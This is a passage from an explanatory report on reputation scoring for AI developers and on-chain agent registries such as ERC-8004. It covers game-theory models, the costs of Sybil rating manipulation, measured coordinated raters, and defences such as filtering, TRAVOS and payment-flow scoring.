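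| Never adopt | 0, −0.20 | 0, 0 |

Developers earn more from a safe product only with users who follow careful media. With everyone else, an unsafe product earns 0.2 more, which is what safety costs. Safety therefore pays only if more than 62.5% of users follow careful media. If the reports from careful media were less than 75% accurate, safety wouldn't pay even if every user followed them.

Users have a reason to pay for careful reports only when between about 30% and 88% of developers are safe. If fewer are safe, users are better off avoiding the products, and if more are safe, they can adopt every product without paying the fee.

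This produces a cycle in which careful media attract users, developers become safer, and users stop paying for reports. Unsafe developers then exploit the trusting users until careful reports are worth buying again. In this setting, the cycle continued indefinitely when half of developers started out safe, but when only 45% did, it ended with only unsafe products and no users.

Correia da Fonseca and colleagues also varied the costs. With reports 90% accurate, cooperation broke down once safety cost more than about 0.25 or information more than about 0.35. They then tried more than a million starting points, and 38.6% ended in the collapsed state. In simulations of smaller populations, where players occasionally changed strategy at random, the market could recover from collapse.

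Their model takes the quality of careful reports as given, but somebody has to find it worthwhile to investigate. Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, treat commentators as self-interested players. A commentator gains b for a correct recommendation and loses c for a wrong one. It can pay k to investigate and be right every time, or guess and be wrong with probability w. If users follow its advice, their payoffs make investigation worthwhile when:

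w × (b + c) > k

Suppose b and c are both 1. If a commentator's guesses are wrong half the time, an investigation is worth up to 1 to it. If 95% of developers are safe, a commentator that calls every developer safe is wrong only 5% of the time, and an investigation is worth at most 0.1. So when most developers are safe, commentators have less reason to look for the ones that aren't. A scorer could pay investigators for checking, whatever they find, instead of relying on their wish to look accurate.

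### Users who stop checking

Users can also check a product themselves. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines trust as checking less often. In its model, a user deals with the same developer for ten rounds. Some users always adopt the product, and some never do. Others check every round and drop a product they find unsafe. A fourth kind checks until it has seen three safe rounds in a row, then checks only a quarter of the time. The last kind does the same after three unsafe rounds, to avoid closely watching a developer it already distrusts.

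In the main setting, adoption earns a developer 4 per round, safety costs 0.5, and the penalty for an unsafe product is 0.1. A developer with a safe product earns 3.5 per round from any user who adopts it. A developer with an unsafe product earns 3.9 per round from a user who never checks, but only 0.39 on average from a user who checks, because it loses that user after the first round. If all users are of these two kinds, safety is more profitable once about 11% of them check.

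This share is much lower than the 62.5% in the media model because the dealings here are repeated rather than one-off, so a developer caught once loses nine further rounds of business. A few vigilant customers could therefore protect everyone else, provided that developers can't identify them and give them a safer version.

But vigilance is hard to sustain, because once every developer is safe, users gain nothing from the effort of checking and do better without it. Bashir and colleagues prove that a market where all developers are safe and all users adopt without checking is stable only if the penalty for an unsafe product exceeds the cost of safety. If unsafe products harm users, a market with only unsafe products and no users is always stable. If unsafe products are somewhat useful and the penalty is too low, users can end up adopting them.

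In the simulations, where the penalty was below the cost of safety, the outcome depended on the cost of checking. When that cost was low, developers became safe. At a checking cost of 0.5, the market swung between safe and unsafe products. At a cost of 1, users stopped checking, developers exploited them, and adoption collapsed.

Developers and users that learned by trial and error did somewhat better. A few users always kept checking because they continued to experiment. Under the study's standard learning settings, safe development survived a checking cost of 1 but disappeared at 2. With more experimentation, 56% of developers were still safe at a cost of 2. With faster learning from recent results, safe development disappeared at 1.5.

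These results support making safety information easy to obtain, for example through published audits, and penalizing unsafe developers. The expected fine has to exceed the cost of safety, so if regulators catch only one unsafe developer in five, each fine has to be more than five times that cost.

All three papers use mathematical models and don't observe real developers. The researchers chose the payoffs, so thresholds such as 62.5% or 11% can't be applied to an actual market. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues also consider only harm to the product's user. If an AI model helps its user harm someone else, the user may not object. A bad safety score would then deter customers only if they cared about other people or feared liability, so reputation is likely to work least well for the harms that most concern governments.

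### Why an undeserved reputation wears out

A developer might also behave safely for years only because outsiders believe it would never do otherwise. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004) proves that under certain conditions such a reputation can't last forever.

The main example is a game between one long-lived player and a series of others who each play once, which can be read as a seller facing new buyers. The seller is careful or careless, and each buyer places a large or a small order. The first number in each cell is the seller's payoff and the second is the buyer's.

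| Seller | Large order | Small order |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Careless | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Being careless raises the seller's payoff by 1, whatever the buyer does. Buyers prefer a large order only if they think the seller is more likely than not to be careful. If everyone knew that the seller cared only about its payoff in a single sale, the seller would be careless and buyers would place small orders.

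If buyers think the seller might be a committed type, who is always careful, an ordinary seller can attract large orders by imitating that type. Buyers don't see how careful the seller is. They see only a report on each sale, which is more likely to be good if the seller was careful.

This works for a while. Earlier work that Cripps and colleagues cite shows that a sufficiently patient seller can expect to earn nearly as much as if it could commit to always being careful. But as buyers grow more certain that the seller is committed, a bad report changes their minds less, so a lapse does the seller less harm. An ordinary seller then has a reason to lapse occasionally, and buyers eventually learn from the lapses that it isn't committed.

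Suppose good reports follow 90% of careful sales and 60% of careless ones, and that an ordinary seller is careless 5% of the time. The ordinary seller then gets good reports on 88.5% of sales, compared with 90% for a committed seller. If buyers start out 99.999% sure that an ordinary seller is committed, one bad report leaves them more than 99.998% sure. But the small difference in rates adds up, and after about 9,600 sales they would typically be no more than 50% sure. The theorem guarantees only that buyers eventually learn the seller isn't committed, which may take longer than the company lasts.

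The seller can't avoid this by never lapsing. If buyers were certain that even an ordinary seller would be careful today, they would learn nothing about the seller's type from today's report. The report would then not affect the seller's reputation, so the seller would have no reason to be careful.

The proof depends on several assumptions:

- Every report is possible whatever the seller does, so no single report proves carelessness.
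- Buyers can eventually distinguish careful from careless sellers by how often each kind of report occurs.
- The seller's type is fixed at the start.
- The committed type's conduct is not what an ordinary seller would choose in a single sale, and buyers have one best response to it.

The result depends on buyers having an imperfect view of what the seller does. If they saw exactly what it did, an ordinary seller would reveal itself with one lapse and lose every future large order, so the reputation could last. Outsiders who learn only of incidents can't observe an AI developer this closely, but inspectors inside the company might. The result also doesn't apply to a developer for which safety is profitable in itself, and a large enough penalty can make it profitable. Bashir and colleagues found the same condition for a stable market of trusting users and safe developers.

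The assumption that a party's type is fixed is probably the least realistic one for AI companies, whose managers, staff and finances change. Cripps and colleagues suggest that models of lasting reputations should let the type change over time, so that buyers are never completely sure of it. A forgetting factor has a similar effect on a beta score. With λ at 0.9, a failure after a very long run without any lowers the score by one twelfth, so even the most trusted party still has a reason to behave well.

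## How fake raters move a score, and what was found in a live agent registry

A party that can rate itself can get a good score without behaving well. How many false ratings it needs depends on how the system combines ratings. A plain average with no limit on rating values is the easiest to move, because one extreme rating is enough.

### Moving a plain average

Suppose an agent has n ratings with a mean of m, and an attacker wants to move the mean to a target τ. One more rating of value v makes the mean (n × m + v)/(n + 1), so the attacker has to submit:

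v = (n + 1) × τ − n × m

If an agent has 100 ratings averaging 60, a single rating of 3,090 raises the mean to 90. If it has 10,000 such ratings, the attacker needs a rating of 300,090 to reach the same mean. A long honest record therefore gives no protection, because the attacker can just submit a larger number. An attacker can lower a score the same way.

If ratings must lie between 0 and 100, the attacker instead needs n(τ − m)/(100 − τ) ratings of 100, which is 300 for the agent with 100 ratings. But an agent with a single rating of 80 still reaches an average of 90 after one false rating of 100.

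### Moving a beta score

In a beta score, an ordinary report adds at most 1 to the good or bad count. After k false positives the score is (r + 1 + k)/(r + s + 2 + k), and solving for k gives the number needed to reach τ:

k = (τ(r + s + 2) − (r + 1))/(1 − τ)

| Record | Score | False positives needed to reach 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 8 |
| 6 good, 4 bad | 0.58 | 38 |
| 60 good, 40 bad | 0.60 | 308 |
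| 600 good, 400 bad | 0.60 | 3,008 |

The number of false ratings needed depends on the target score as well as the party's record. The party with 60 good and 40 bad outcomes needs 103 false positive ratings to reach 0.8 and 3,998 to reach 0.99.

When a party has a good record, lowering its score takes fewer false reports than raising it. Lowering the score to τ takes (r + 1)/τ − (r + s + 2) false negative reports, where r and s are the party's counts of good and bad outcomes. A party with 950 good and 50 bad outcomes scores 0.95, and a rival can push it below 0.9 with 55 false reports. The victim then needs 1,026 good outcomes to regain its original score.

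A forgetting factor makes flooding easier, because real reports lose weight as the attacker adds fake ones. If the factor λ is 0.9 and a party has a long record with a 60% success rate, 29 fake positive reports in a row raise its score to 0.9. Without forgetting, the 60/40 record needs 308.

Discounting unknown raters helps, but one trusted account can undo it. Under Jøsang and Ismail's rule, a rater with no record adds nothing, so a ring of new accounts can't raise its own standing. But an attacker might also control an account with eight genuine good outcomes. If that account reports 1,000 good outcomes for each of 40 new accounts, each new account gets a record worth about 7.9 good outcomes. If all 40 then report 1,000 good outcomes for a party with 60 good and 40 bad outcomes, they add about 314 to its good count, enough to raise its score to 0.9.

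The beta rule therefore limits the effect of a single report, but it offers little protection against someone who can submit hundreds. In practice, the level of protection depends on how much each report costs.

### How ERC-8004 stores ratings

ERC-8004 is a good place to look for an answer, because anyone with a blockchain wallet can rate almost any agent. Its contracts (programs that run on the blockchain) have been live on Ethereum since January 2026, according to *AgentValve*. The standard defines three registries:

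- The Identity Registry gives each agent a numbered token that links to a registration file. The file contains the agent's name, a description and the addresses where other programs can reach it.
- The Reputation Registry stores ratings.
- The Validation Registry lets an agent request an independent check of its work, for example by having someone run the job again or by supplying a cryptographic proof.

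*The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin and Chen, 2026) analysed 386,665 agent registrations. The most detailed study of the ratings, *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* by Xihan Xiong and colleagues, found no Validation Registry in use on the main networks it studied, so buyers there could rely only on the ratings.

According to QuickNode's *ERC-8004 Reputation Registry* (2026), a rating contains the agent's number, the rater's address, a counter for that rater's ratings of the agent, a value, the number of decimal places in the value, two tags and the address of the service. The rater can also link to a file with details such as a proof of payment. In an example from SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide*, an uptime of 99.77% is entered as 9977 with two decimal places.

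The first draft of *ERC-8004*, from August 2025, required an agent to authorise each customer before that customer could rate it. A later draft still required a signed authorisation and limited scores to between 0 and 100. The deployed contracts have neither rule. Without authorisation, an agent can no longer shut out unhappy customers by choosing its raters, but a rival can also post false complaints without the agent's permission. Authorisation never stopped false praise, because an agent could authorise its own accomplices.

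The only check the deployed contracts make on who is rating blocks an agent's registered owner and operators from rating it. The check compares addresses, so an owner can get past it with a second wallet. A developer guide from QuickNode (2026) lists the rejection of self-feedback as a common error and gives the fix as "Connect a different wallet." This is reasonable advice for a developer testing a program, but a dishonest owner can use the same method to rate their own agent.

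### Four conditions for a usable score

Xiong and colleagues collected every rating on Ethereum and two cheaper blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base, from the registries' launch to 13 May 2026. They found about 155,000 ratings of 34,000 agents. Ramji and colleagues reported fewer than 4,000 ratings, perhaps because they covered only Ethereum, where Xiong and colleagues found 3,058.

They tested whether an average of these ratings could serve as a trust signal, using four conditions: the ratings must measure the same thing, a few false ratings must not be able to move the average freely, each rating must follow a real interaction, and manipulation must cost more than the manipulator can gain. They concluded that the average met none of these conditions.

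Ratings don't share a common scale. The value can be a score, a response time, a yes or no, or an amount of money. An agent with one rating for an 89% success rate and another for a response time of 560 milliseconds has an average of 324.5, which rises if the agent gets slower. On Base, 764 values were above 100, and 730 of those recorded revenue. Averaging only ratings with the same tag doesn't fully solve the problem. Of the 19 Ethereum ratings tagged "review", some used a five-point scale and others a hundred-point scale, so a 4 could mean excellent or terrible.

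**Resistance to false ratings.** The contract accepts positive or negative ratings of up to 10^38. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would bring its average to 0. This attack fails if the reader ignores extreme values. QuickNode's explorer, for example, counts only values from 0 to 100, so an attacker would need 171 ratings of 0 to push the same agent's average below 90.

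Raters declared neither a payment nor a task in 98.7% to 100% of ratings, depending on the blockchain. They might have been real customers who left out these details, so Xiong and colleagues also looked for payments. On Base, 93.8% of raters, who supplied 94.9% of the ratings, had never made the kind of authorised digital-dollar transfer that x402 uses.

This does not prove that the ratings were invented. A customer may have paid by ordinary transfer or used a free service, and a monitoring program does not need to buy anything to check whether an agent responds. Many Ethereum tags, such as "reachable", describe that kind of check. But a buyer cannot tell from the registry which raters ever contacted the agent.

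A rating costs only the network's transaction fee. Xiong and colleagues calculated the lowest cost of moving an agent's score across 90. For the median agent, this took one rating, which cost $0.0027 on Base, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.055 on Ethereum.

A beta score would raise these prices, but not enough to deter manipulation. An agent with one rating of 80, entered as 0.8 good and 0.2 bad, would need nine fake positive ratings to reach 0.9, which would cost about two cents on Base. The party with 60 good and 40 bad outcomes would need 308, which would cost 83 cents on Base and $17 on Ethereum, not counting the cost of setting up wallets.

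Xiong and colleagues compare the cost of the attack on Base with the payments agents had received there. Among agents whose payments they could trace, the median was $0.70, 259 times that cost. This is only a rough guide to the possible gain, because an attacker can't collect money that an agent has already been paid. The researchers didn't check whether any buyer lost money by trusting a false score.

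### Raters with the same source of funds

To check whether people manipulate scores in practice, Xiong and colleagues looked for groups of raters under common control. A new wallet needs some of the network's currency to pay fees, and someone has to send it. They recorded who first funded each rater and grouped raters whose funding led back to the same wallet, even if the raters were on different blockchains.

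| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Raters flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no valid rating left after removing flagged raters | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median effect of flagged ratings on the score, where others remain | +11.0 points | −9.1 points | −0.2 points |

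These figures come from the October 2026 revision and differ from those in earlier versions. Even within this revision, one table gives the share of agents left without a rating as 15.5%, 72.3% and 89.4%, so the exact percentages deserve less weight than the general pattern.

Unrelated raters can share a funder, because an exchange typically pays withdrawals to thousands of customers from a few of its own wallets. If 1,000 independent raters had each received funds from one of five exchange wallets, the method would put them in five groups and flag them all. Xiong and colleagues excluded funders that were smart contracts, but exchanges' withdrawal wallets are usually ordinary ones, and the paper describes no step for removing them. Matching addresses across blockchains could make the error worse, since an exchange may use the same address on several.

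A platform that creates wallets for its customers and puts a few cents in each would also look like one person with many false names. Xiong and colleagues examined platforms when they studied registrations but don't report a similar check for raters.

The payment data give another reason for caution. On Base, 770 ratings included a declared proof of payment, and the method flagged 713 of them (92.6%), the same rate as for ratings with no evidence. Xiong and colleagues conclude that a declared proof means little, because a rater can enter anything in that field. But they also report that 669 of the proofs corresponded to real payments, nearly all into the escrow account of one job marketplace, so at least 612 of the flagged ratings refer to a real payment. Some raters may have copied another customer's payment details or hired an accomplice. Others may be genuine customers whose wallets came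 from the same source.

The method also misses some groups. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets through a smart contract, so the rule about ordinary funders would not have linked them. Xiong and colleagues found the operator by tracing the transactions. Independent customers would be very unlikely to behave as alike as these wallets did. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 then did nothing more. Of the 80, 56 made exactly eight transactions before their ten ratings.

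Other groups also show a pattern that a shared exchange wouldn't explain. On Ethereum, nine raters with one funder gave 90 ratings to three agents, and 89% of the ratings were 100. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 raters with one funder produced 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, about three-quarters of all the ratings there. They submitted 6,295 of these within 24 hours. A buyer would be wrong to count these 20 wallets as separate customers, whoever ran them.

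That second group is an odd example of false praise, though, because 73% of its ratings were 70. Flagged ratings typically lowered an agent's score on BNB Smart Chain and hardly changed it on Base. They raised it only on Ethereum, where the increase was largest for agents that offered a service, with a median of 15.9 points. The Ethereum ratings therefore look the most like an attempt to win customers. The BNB Smart Chain ratings might come from an automated testing service or from someone generating activity for its own sake, but the funding records aren't enough to tell which.

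A simpler fact supports the general conclusion without relying on funders. About 41% of the rated agents on Base had no link to a registration file, so the registry gave customers no way to reach them. Some may have had customers through other channels, but it's hard to believe that all 11,800 did.

Most ratings on Base and BNB Smart Chain therefore probably came from automated programs and reveal little about customers' experience. The evidence doesn't show that 90.6% of raters on Base were impostors. The abstract says flagged raters showed "coordinated Sybil behavior", but the detailed analysis refers more cautiously to candidate campaigns. *AgentValve* also uses the word "candidate", but it draws on the same measurements, so it isn't independent confirmation.

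The obvious next test is to label the wallets of known exchanges and platforms, exclude them as funders and repeat the count. Outsiders could attempt part of this on Ethereum, because *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) covers the first 10,000 agents registered there.

### A second look at Ethereum

*Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, a separate analysis that OB-David posted on Ethereum's research forum, found that 95.2% of agents on Ethereum had no raters between 29 January and 9 June 2026. Xiong and colleagues' figures give the same share, which suggests that both studies counted the registry correctly.

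Of the 1,652 agents with any raters in OB-David's data, only 35 had more than four. Nearly nine in ten (1,473) had exactly one, so their whole reputation depended on a single wallet. A buyer would need to know who owned that wallet, and no formula for combining ratings can show that.

OB-David didn't test for coordinated raters, so the post neither supports nor contradicts the 73.5% figure for Ethereum. OB-David did find that more active agents tended to have better adjusted reputations, but thinks this is more likely because they have more chances to receive feedback than because the ratings reflect some real work. Registered agents rarely rated one another, and most ratings came from ordinary wallets.

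Commenters on the post suggested that agents may evaluate one another privately and record few of the results on the blockchain. OB-David agreed that this limits the analysis, especially on Ethereum, where high fees discourage people from recording feedback. Private evaluations might show a healthier market, but they wouldn't help a stranger who can see only the public ratings.

### What the registry was meant to do

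A defender of ERC-8004 could object that Xiong and colleagues tested a score nobody is supposed to use. Ethereum's specification warns that summaries are open to Sybil attacks unless the reader chooses which raters to count, and its stated aim is to make ratings public in a common format. In the deployed version, the summary function won't run without a list of raters. CryptoSlate also describes the standard as a shared record from which marketplaces, insurers and auditors can compute their own scores.

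Xiong and colleagues accept that this was the intention, and they discussed their findings with the Ethereum team before publishing the revision. But they reply that the remedy doesn't exist yet. The specification's designers expected others to build systems for rating the raters, and Xiong and colleagues found none. For now, a buyer who has to name trustworthy raters must find them some other way. *Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)*, a proposal on the same research forum, adds that the remedy requires raters to be identifiable, which lets outsiders link one customer's dealings and infer its business.

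The objection holds against the attack that uses a single enormous rating. Some services already avoid that attack, including QuickNode's explorer and Helixa, which ignores the raw average and computes its own score for agents on Base. The objection is weaker against the lack of evidence. A scorer can discard absurd values, convert scales and leave out suspicious wallets, but it still has to work out which remaining ratings followed a real job, and about 99% of the records contain nothing that would help.

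## Defences against fake raters

If a scorer can't check whether a report followed a real job, the simplest alternative is to check whether the report agrees with everyone else's.

### Removing raters who disagree

Whitby, Jøsang and Indulska designed a filter for beta scores on the assumption that most raters are honest. It works in rounds:

1. Add up all the reports and compute the pooled score.
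2. For each rater, work out the beta density that this rater's reports would give on their own.
3. Remove the rater if the pooled score falls in the lowest or highest 1% of that density. (Designers can choose a different percentage.)
4. Compute the pooled score again from the remaining raters, and repeat until a round removes nobody.

Suppose ten raters report on an agent that succeeds 80% of the time. Each honest rater reports eight good outcomes and two bad ones, while each fake rater reports ten bad ones. The middle 98% of an honest rater's density runs from about 0.43 to 0.96, and a fake rater's runs from about 0.001 to 0.34. The filter keeps a rater only if the pooled score lies inside that rater's range.

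| Fake raters out of ten | Score without the filter | Raters the filter removes | Score with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.56 | The 3 fakes | 0.79 |
| 4 | 0.48 | The 4 fakes | 0.79 |
| 5 | 0.40 | All ten | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.32 | The 4 honest raters | 0.02 |
| 7 | 0.25 | The 3 honest raters | 0.01 |

With five fakes, the pooled score is outside both ranges, so the filter removes every rater and the agent returns to a newcomer's score. With six or more, the filter removes the honest raters and does more damage than having no filter.

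A minority can also get past the filter by lying moderately. If four fake raters each report five good and five bad outcomes, the filter keeps them all, and the score is 0.68 instead of 0.79. Because the pool adds up outcomes, one rater can also outweigh the rest by reporting many of them. If nine raters are honest and the tenth claims 100 bad outcomes, the pooled score drops to 0.38 and the filter removes all ten. Capping the number of outcomes each rater can report prevents this.

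The filter would do little for ERC-8004, because nearly nine in ten rated agents on Ethereum had only one rater, with no other raters to compare against for disagreement.

### Paying raters for honest reports

A scorer can also pay raters in a way that makes honesty worthwhile. Paying them to agree with each other doesn't work, as an example in *Network Economics* (Loiseau, 2016) shows. In the example, a product is equally likely to be of high or low quality, and each customer has an 85% chance of a good experience if the quality is high and a 45% chance if it is low. After one customer has a bad experience, there is still a 54% chance that another customer of the same product had a good one. If the scorer pays for matching reports, the first customer is therefore more likely to be paid for falsely reporting a good experience than for telling the truth.

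Peer prediction pays each rater according to how well their report predicts another rater's report. For example, the scorer might treat a bad report as a forecast that the other rater has a 54% chance of reporting a good experience, and a good report as a forecast of 71%. Under the logarithmic score, a customer who had a bad experience then expects a penalty of 0.69 for reporting it truthfully and 0.76 for reporting a good one. Raters therefore do best by telling the truth if the other raters are honest.

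But raters do even better if they all claim to be satisfied, whatever happened. Each then gets a penalty of only 0.34, compared with an average of 0.63 when everyone is honest. Loiseau considers this outcome less likely, which is reasonable for customers who have never met. But an operator who controls all the accounts can easily coordinate them, so Sybil raters can profit from peer prediction even though it helps with careless or timid raters.

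### Judging raters by their past reports

TRAVOS, a method that Teacy and colleagues developed before HABIT, checks each rater's earlier reports against what the buyer later experienced, so it doesn't require most raters to be honest.

In TRAVOS, the buyer divides the scale from 0 to 1 into bands, say five of equal width. When a rater reports on a seller, the buyer looks up the rater's earlier reports that fell in the same band and counts the good and bad outcomes of its own dealings with those sellers. These counts give a beta distribution, and the area under its curve inside the band is the estimated probability that the new report is accurate. The lower this probability, the closer TRAVOS moves the report to the uniform prior, which carries no evidence.

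In one example, an agent has three honest raters and seven fake ones. Each honest rater reports eight good outcomes and two bad ones, which gives a score of 0.75, in the band from 0.6 to 0.8. Suppose that after earlier reports in this band, the buyer had 14 good outcomes and six bad ones. The probability that the new report is accurate is then 0.69, and it counts as 3.3 good outcomes and 1.1 bad. Each fake rater's report is in the lowest band. If the buyer had eight good outcomes and two bad ones with sellers that this rater condemned in the past, the probability is almost zero, and the new report adds nothing to the score. The agent's score is 0.72, compared with 0.25 under plain addition and 0.01 under the filter.

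For this protection, the buyer needs ten or 20 dealings of its own to assess each rater in each band, although one dealing can test several raters. TRAVOS is much weaker without that history. An unknown rater's probability of accuracy is 0.2, because the band covers a fifth of the scale, so each new fake account still adds about 0.25 good and 0.75 bad outcomes. If the seven fakes are new accounts, the score is 0.57, and if there are 100 of them, it is 0.31. Jøsang and Ismail's discounting rule is safer here because it gives unknown raters no weight.

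Bands make it harder to build credibility for a particular lie. A rater who wants to condemn a good seller needs a record of accurate warnings about bad ones, and praising good sellers won't provide it. But a patient attacker can give those warnings and then lie until the buyer notices. An honest rater can also lose credibility when a seller changes, because the rater's earlier, accurate report then looks wrong.

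Most tests of such methods have been simple simulations run by their designers. In an undergraduate project, *Safeguarding E-Commerce against Advisor Cheating Behaviors*, Zhang (2012) instead compared four methods, including TRAVOS and the beta system with its filter, in the same simulated market. Zhang used three attacks and a Sybil version of each. In the constant attack, raters always lie. In the camouflage attack, they report honestly at first, and in the whitewashing attack, they drop accounts that have lost credibility. None of the four methods withstood all six attacks.

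Most pairs of methods withstood all six attacks if they discounted raters first and filtered afterwards. The order matters because a filter keeps the ratings that carry the most weight. In the example with seven fakes, discounting first reduces the fakes' weight to nothing, so a filter would then keep the honest ratings. If the filter ran first, it would remove the honest raters and leave only the fakes to discount. These results come from a simulation of attacks that Zhang chose, and an attacker who knew about the combination might do better.

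### Why scores need a trusted starting point

Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no scoring rule can be proof against Sybil identities if it treats all identities alike and gives some of them higher scores than others. A rule treats identities alike if swapping the names of any two, along with all their ratings, swaps their scores and leaves all other scores unchanged.

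Fake accounts can manipulate any score based only on the pattern of recommendations. In a small network, Ana and Ben each recommend Cleo, and nobody recommends Max. Any sensible score puts Cleo above Max. Max then creates three accounts, Ana2, Ben2 and Cleo2, and uses the first two to recommend the third. Because the two groups have identical patterns, the formula has to give Cleo and Cleo2 the same score, so Max now controls an account that ties for first place. A more elaborate formula doesn't help, because Max can copy whatever pattern it rewards.

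Loiseau cites a stronger theorem, under which no such ranking is safe even if each attacker can add only one identity instead of copying the whole network. PageRank, which Google developed to rank web pages by their links, is vulnerable for this reason, as are the plain beta score and Whitby and colleagues' filter.

The proof fails if the score starts from someone the buyer already trusts. Suppose a buyer trusts Ana from experience and follows her recommendations, which lead to Cleo. Max's accounts form a group with the same shape as the real network, but no recommendation leads from Ana to any of them, so Cleo2 scores zero. To raise that score, Max has to persuade someone in the real network to recommend him.

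Maximum flow treats each recommendation as a pipe whose capacity is the amount of trust it expresses. A party's score is the most trust that can flow to it from the buyer. Someone with fake accounts can connect them with pipes of any size, but the buyer's trust can reach them only through pipes from real participants, so adding more accounts can't raise his score.

Fake raters can't raise Max's score, but he can still improve his rank by lowering someone else's. Suppose the buyer trusts Max with 5 units and Cleo with 3, and Max trusts Cleo with 5. Cleo's flow is 8, with 3 units coming directly from the buyer and 5 through Max, and Max's flow is 5. If Max withdraws his recommendation of Cleo, Cleo's flow falls to 3 and Max ranks above Cleo.

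PathRank, which ranks parties by the shortest path of trust from the buyer, prevents this too. Any path to Cleo through Max is longer than the path to Max himself. If Cleo ranks above Max, her position therefore can't depend on his recommendation, and he gains nothing by withdrawing it. But PathRank ignores corroboration, so ten equally trusted friends who recommend the same seller count no more than one.

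Later work has refined these results but still relies on assumptions. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues revisited a 2011 proof that systems meeting three requirements can't prevent the most profitable Sybil attacks. They found that the proof no longer holds under more rigorous definitions of how an attacker benefits, and proposed requirements for resisting such attacks. Christiano (2016), in *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems*, complains that many working systems depend on keeping their algorithms secret or avoiding high stakes, and proposes one with a proven guarantee under very pessimistic assumptions.

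### Ratings that follow the money

Anduin, a system from the payments company Circle, uses the buyer's own spending as its trusted starting point, so nobody has to write a review. Ramji and colleagues built it on 66 million x402 payments, worth only $6.1 million in total. The system creates a network that links each buyer to the providers it has paid.

Anduin rates a new provider by following three-step routes from the buyer to a provider the buyer already pays, then to another customer of that provider, and then to the new provider, which that customer also pays. The amounts paid limit how much trust can flow along each step. Ramji and colleagues compare three ways of adding up the flow, with an example where the buyer has paid a known provider $4. One fellow customer has paid the known provider and the new one $8 each, and another has paid them $1 each.

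- Under strict maximum flow, the new provider scores 4, because nothing beyond the buyer's own $4 can enter the network.
- Under the summed rule, each fellow customer gets a separate allowance of up to $4, so the score is 4 + 1, or 5.
- Under the amplified rule, the two allowances form a common pool of $8, and the score is 8.

All three rules limit what an attacker can achieve. Suppose the attacker owns the new provider and creates thousands of fake buyers, who can pay it any amount because the money comes straight back. But a route counts only if it passes through a provider the buyer already uses, so the fake buyers have to spend real money there. If they spend a total of m dollars there, the attacker's provider can't score above m, however many fake buyers there are.

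Collaborative filtering, the "customers like you also bought" method, has no such limit because it counts people instead of money. Each fake buyer makes one tiny payment to a known provider and one to the attacker. To outrank a provider that shares five customers with the known one, the attacker needs six fake buyers, which cost about 20 cents in fees at an average of 1.7 cents per payment.

Ramji and colleagues tested the rules on 813 buyers that paid an established provider for the first time in the 30 days after 21 June 2026. They checked how often each rule had ranked that provider first, out of an average of 381 candidates. They also simulated an attacker and calculated the least it would have to spend to rank first, or in the top five, on all 813 buyers' lists.

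| Rule | Next provider ranked first | Cost of first place | Cost of a top-five place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of buyers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $7,350 |
| Fellow customers' spending | 12.1% | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Collaborative filtering | 23.2% | $358 | $138 |
| Strict maximum flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $2,420 |
| Summed rule | 20.0% | $4,330 | $1,420 |
| Amplified rule | 22.8% | $8,259 | $1,661 |

The amplified rule's attack cost of $8,259 is 20% of what the 813 buyers had spent, compared with 0.9% for collaborative filtering. Ramji and colleagues also emphasise Anduin's accuracy of 23.6%, but they compare it with ranking by number of buyers, which was right 3.7% of the time. Collaborative filtering was right 23.2% of the time, so Anduin is more resistant to attack but hardly more accurate. The 23.6% also comes from a version that uses the logarithm of the amount paid, while the attack costs come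 from a version that uses the amount plus fees, which was right 22.8% of the time.

The 20% figure makes the most valuable targets look safer than they are. The largest buyer had spent $12,612 in 90 days, and an attacker could reach the top of its list for $291, or 2.3% of that. Anduin is a large improvement over collaborative filtering, under which the attack would have cost $1.86, but $291 is still a small sum for someone who hopes to steal thousands. The true cost may also be lower, because the fake buyers' payments buy real services that the attacker may be able to use or resell.

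The guarantee also requires that the attacker own none of the providers the buyer already pays, which is hard to ensure in a market where a typical purchase costs a cent. Suppose an attacker honestly sells a buyer $1 of exchange-rate lookups, then sets up a second provider and creates 100 fake buyers, each of which pays $1 to each provider. The attacker gets all that money back and loses only the 200 fees, or $3.40. The second provider now scores about 100 under the summed and amplified rules. Strict maximum flow would limit its score to about 1, the amount the buyer has spent, but that rule tied several providers for first place for 78% of buyers and rarely ranked the right one first.

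Buyers with no payment history get no ratings, because they have no starting point. Ramji and colleagues suggest that these buyers start with a curated list of providers, which means trusting whoever curates it. A new provider also has no rating until a suitable customer pays it. Only 3,656 of the 136,646 buyers with a history paid anyone in the 30 days after the cut-off, so the 813 buyers in the test are unusually active.

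A payment is weak evidence of quality. About half of the buyer-provider pairs had only one payment between them. Some of those buyers may have been disappointed and left, yet Anduin counts their payments in the provider's favour. The accuracy test has the same flaw, because it measures whether a rule predicts the next purchase, not whether the buyer was satisfied. Counting the number of days on which a buyer paid, which gives more weight to returning customers, raised accuracy to 25.5%. Ramji and colleagues left this version out of their attack tests because they couldn't put a price on the time an attacker would spend waiting.

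Basing scores on payments alone rules out false blame from rivals, but only because nobody can file a complaint, including customers who were cheated.

Circle has a commercial interest in these results, because a rating system built on payment records would make payments in its digital dollar more useful. That interest doesn't affect whether the proof of the bound is valid, but it is a reason to be cautious about the choice of test and rival systems until someone outside the company repeats the work.

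### Capping the money at risk

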